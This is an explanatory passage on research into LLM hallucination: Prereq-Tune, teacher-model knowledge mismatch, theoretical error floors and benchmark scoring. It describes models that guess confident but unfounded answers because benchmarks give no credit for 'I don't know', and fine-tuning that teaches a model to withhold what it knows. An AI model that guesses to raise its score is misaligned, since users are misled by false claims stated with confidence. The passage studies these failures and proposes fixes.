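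When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model described a small yellow dog and its owner, a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote only that *Sam and Friends* was a series of short films featuring puppets. A developer who uses a model to check training pairs faces a similar risk if that model has learned to approve details it cannot verify.

### Teaching the facts first

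A developer can leave the answer unchanged and teach the model the missing facts before teaching it the task. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this method Prereq-Tune in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*.

Suppose a training pair asks when John Estes was born and gives 1987 as the answer, but the model has never learned anything about Estes. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards it for producing a plausible year. Prereq-Tune first trains a small set of added weights, the knowledge module, on several paraphrases of the fact. It then freezes that module and trains a second one, the skill module, to answer the question. With θ₀ as the original model's weights, the three stages use these weights:

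- learning the facts: θ₀ + knowledge module
- learning the skill: θ₀ + frozen knowledge module + skill module
- in use: θ₀ + skill module

By the second stage, the model has already learned that Estes was born in 1987, so training on the pair rewards it for retrieving a fact instead of guessing one. The pair's text is unchanged, but the hidden information z is now inside the model. Developers remove the knowledge module before use, hoping that the skill module will retrieve facts from the original model in the same way.

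The method also works with invented people. Liu and colleagues made several versions of the facts about each person. In one version, the model learns only Avery Linwood's birth year, and in another, only the birthplace. The request for a biography stays the same, but the correct biography contains only what the current knowledge module has learned. The skill module therefore learns to leave out what the model does not know. Training on ordinary biographies seldom teaches this.

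The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The percentages for biographies and medical summaries are the share of claims that were true. For the short questions, the invented data also included real examples.

| Training | Biographies: true | Claims per biography | Medical summaries: true | Short questions: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| Real data, familiar subjects only | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
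| Invented data, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Invented data, Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

The last two rows use the same invented data, so comparing them shows most clearly what learning the facts first contributes. For biographies, it almost tripled the share of true claims. Part of that improvement came from the model writing less. Multiplying the two biography columns gives roughly 7 true claims per biography for both ordinary training on real data and Prereq-Tune, but 14 false claims for ordinary training and 9 for Prereq-Tune. Keeping only familiar subjects is simpler and achieved much of the same reduction in false claims, but it did not help with medical summaries or short questions.

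Length also matters when comparing this study with Kang and colleagues'. When Liu and colleagues used that team's reinforcement learning method to generate biographies, only 33.2% of the claims were true. They attribute the difference from Kang and colleagues' result to the original model's much shorter biographies, which averaged only 2.7 claims.

Two further tests support the explanation that the skill module retrieves facts rather than storing them. In the first, Liu and colleagues gave one knowledge module the fact that an invented person, Mira Telka, is an astrophysicist, and another the fact that she is an architect. The model's answers about such people matched whichever knowledge module was in place about 95% of the time, although the skill module had not been trained on them. In the second test, the model without any knowledge module could answer only 4.0% of questions about the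 invented people in its training data, compared with 58.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

Prereq-Tune suits models that answer from memory. An assistant that should rely on a supplied manual needs training pairs that teach it to use the manual. Training it on facts missing from the manual would not teach it to do that.

### A larger model as the teacher

When training data contains answers that a model does not know, those answers often come from a larger model. According to the knowledge-mismatch hypothesis, fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know teaches it to guess, and fine-tuning it to decline questions it could answer teaches it to withhold what it knows. Wee and Baghdadi tested the first part of the hypothesis by training a small model on a larger model's trivia answers. Wrong answers increased by an average of 125%, which fits the hypothesis.

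The increases in that average ranged from 44% to 234%, depending on how long training lasted. On 17,524 test questions, one round of training on the larger model's data led to 1,185 more correct answers and 493 more wrong ones than one round on the small model's own data. After four rounds, the larger model's data led to 871 more correct answers and 1,507 more wrong ones. Someone who considers a wrong answer as bad as a correct answer is good would prefer the larger model's data after one round but not after four.

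The two training sets also differed in how many examples ended in "I don't know". The larger model knew more, so its set had fewer. By the averaging argument, that difference alone would make the small model attempt more questions. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, researchers could keep the number of "I don't know" replies the same in both sets and vary only whether the small model knew the answers to the other questions.

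### Errors from error-free data

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained only on true statements will still produce false ones. Their proof compares writing with judging. Let V be the set of true outputs and E the set of plausible false ones. Any language model can serve as a judge if it accepts an output whenever its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false outputs. Suppose the judge sees an equal mix of true outputs from the training distribution and random false ones. Then:

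model's rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the model's rate of outputs above that threshold and the rate in the data. By the rescaling argument, training tends to keep this gap small. For a stranger's birthday, there are 364 false dates for every true one, and no judge can do much better than chance, which means an error rate close to 50%. Nearly every date the model gives will therefore be false.

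For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, a second result gives a floor that depends mainly on the singleton rate. This is the share of training examples whose question appears only once and has a real answer instead of "I don't know". With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false outputs ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If a fifth of 100 million examples are singletons, the floor is about 18% when δ is zero. With 10,000 examples, a more typical number for fine-tuning, the correction for N is 0.90, so the formula gives a floor of at most about 10%.

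This result confirms that checking training outputs for truth is not enough. "Error-free" here means that every training output is true, whether or not its input supports it. The restaurant listings in the price example were error-free in this sense.

Aligning pairs can still help despite this result. The singleton rate leaves out "I don't know" replies, so if every question with an unknowable answer has such a reply in the training data, the rate is zero and this floor disappears. Cleaning half of the singletons roughly halves the rate. When the input contains the price, the model can copy it, so the price is no longer a fact without a pattern.

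A model trained on aligned pairs can still produce ungrounded details. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contains everything needed to reach the right answer, 1. A related model that spelled out the letters first got it right. Kalai and colleagues classify this as a poor-model error. Poor modeling may also partly explain why models trained on ToTTo's faithful references still invented details. A fine-tuned model can also receive inputs unlike its training pairs, or retain behavior from pre-training that the pairs do not correct.

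Kalai and colleagues consider hallucination avoidable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But its output would be a poor match for the text that a base model, which has only been pre-trained, learns to imitate.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that later training often fails to remove the habit of guessing because of how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would score zero. Answering would then raise a model's expected score only if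 its chance of being right is above t.

For models trained on Gekhman and colleagues' half-unknown mixture, the scoring rule determines which one ranks higher. The model trained on the original answers got 43.0% of all test questions right and 57.0% wrong. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to the unknown training questions got about 36.3% right and 22.4% wrong, and declined the rest. The first model has higher ordinary accuracy. With t = 0.5, each wrong answer loses one point, so the first model scores −14.0 per 100 questions and the second scores +13.9.
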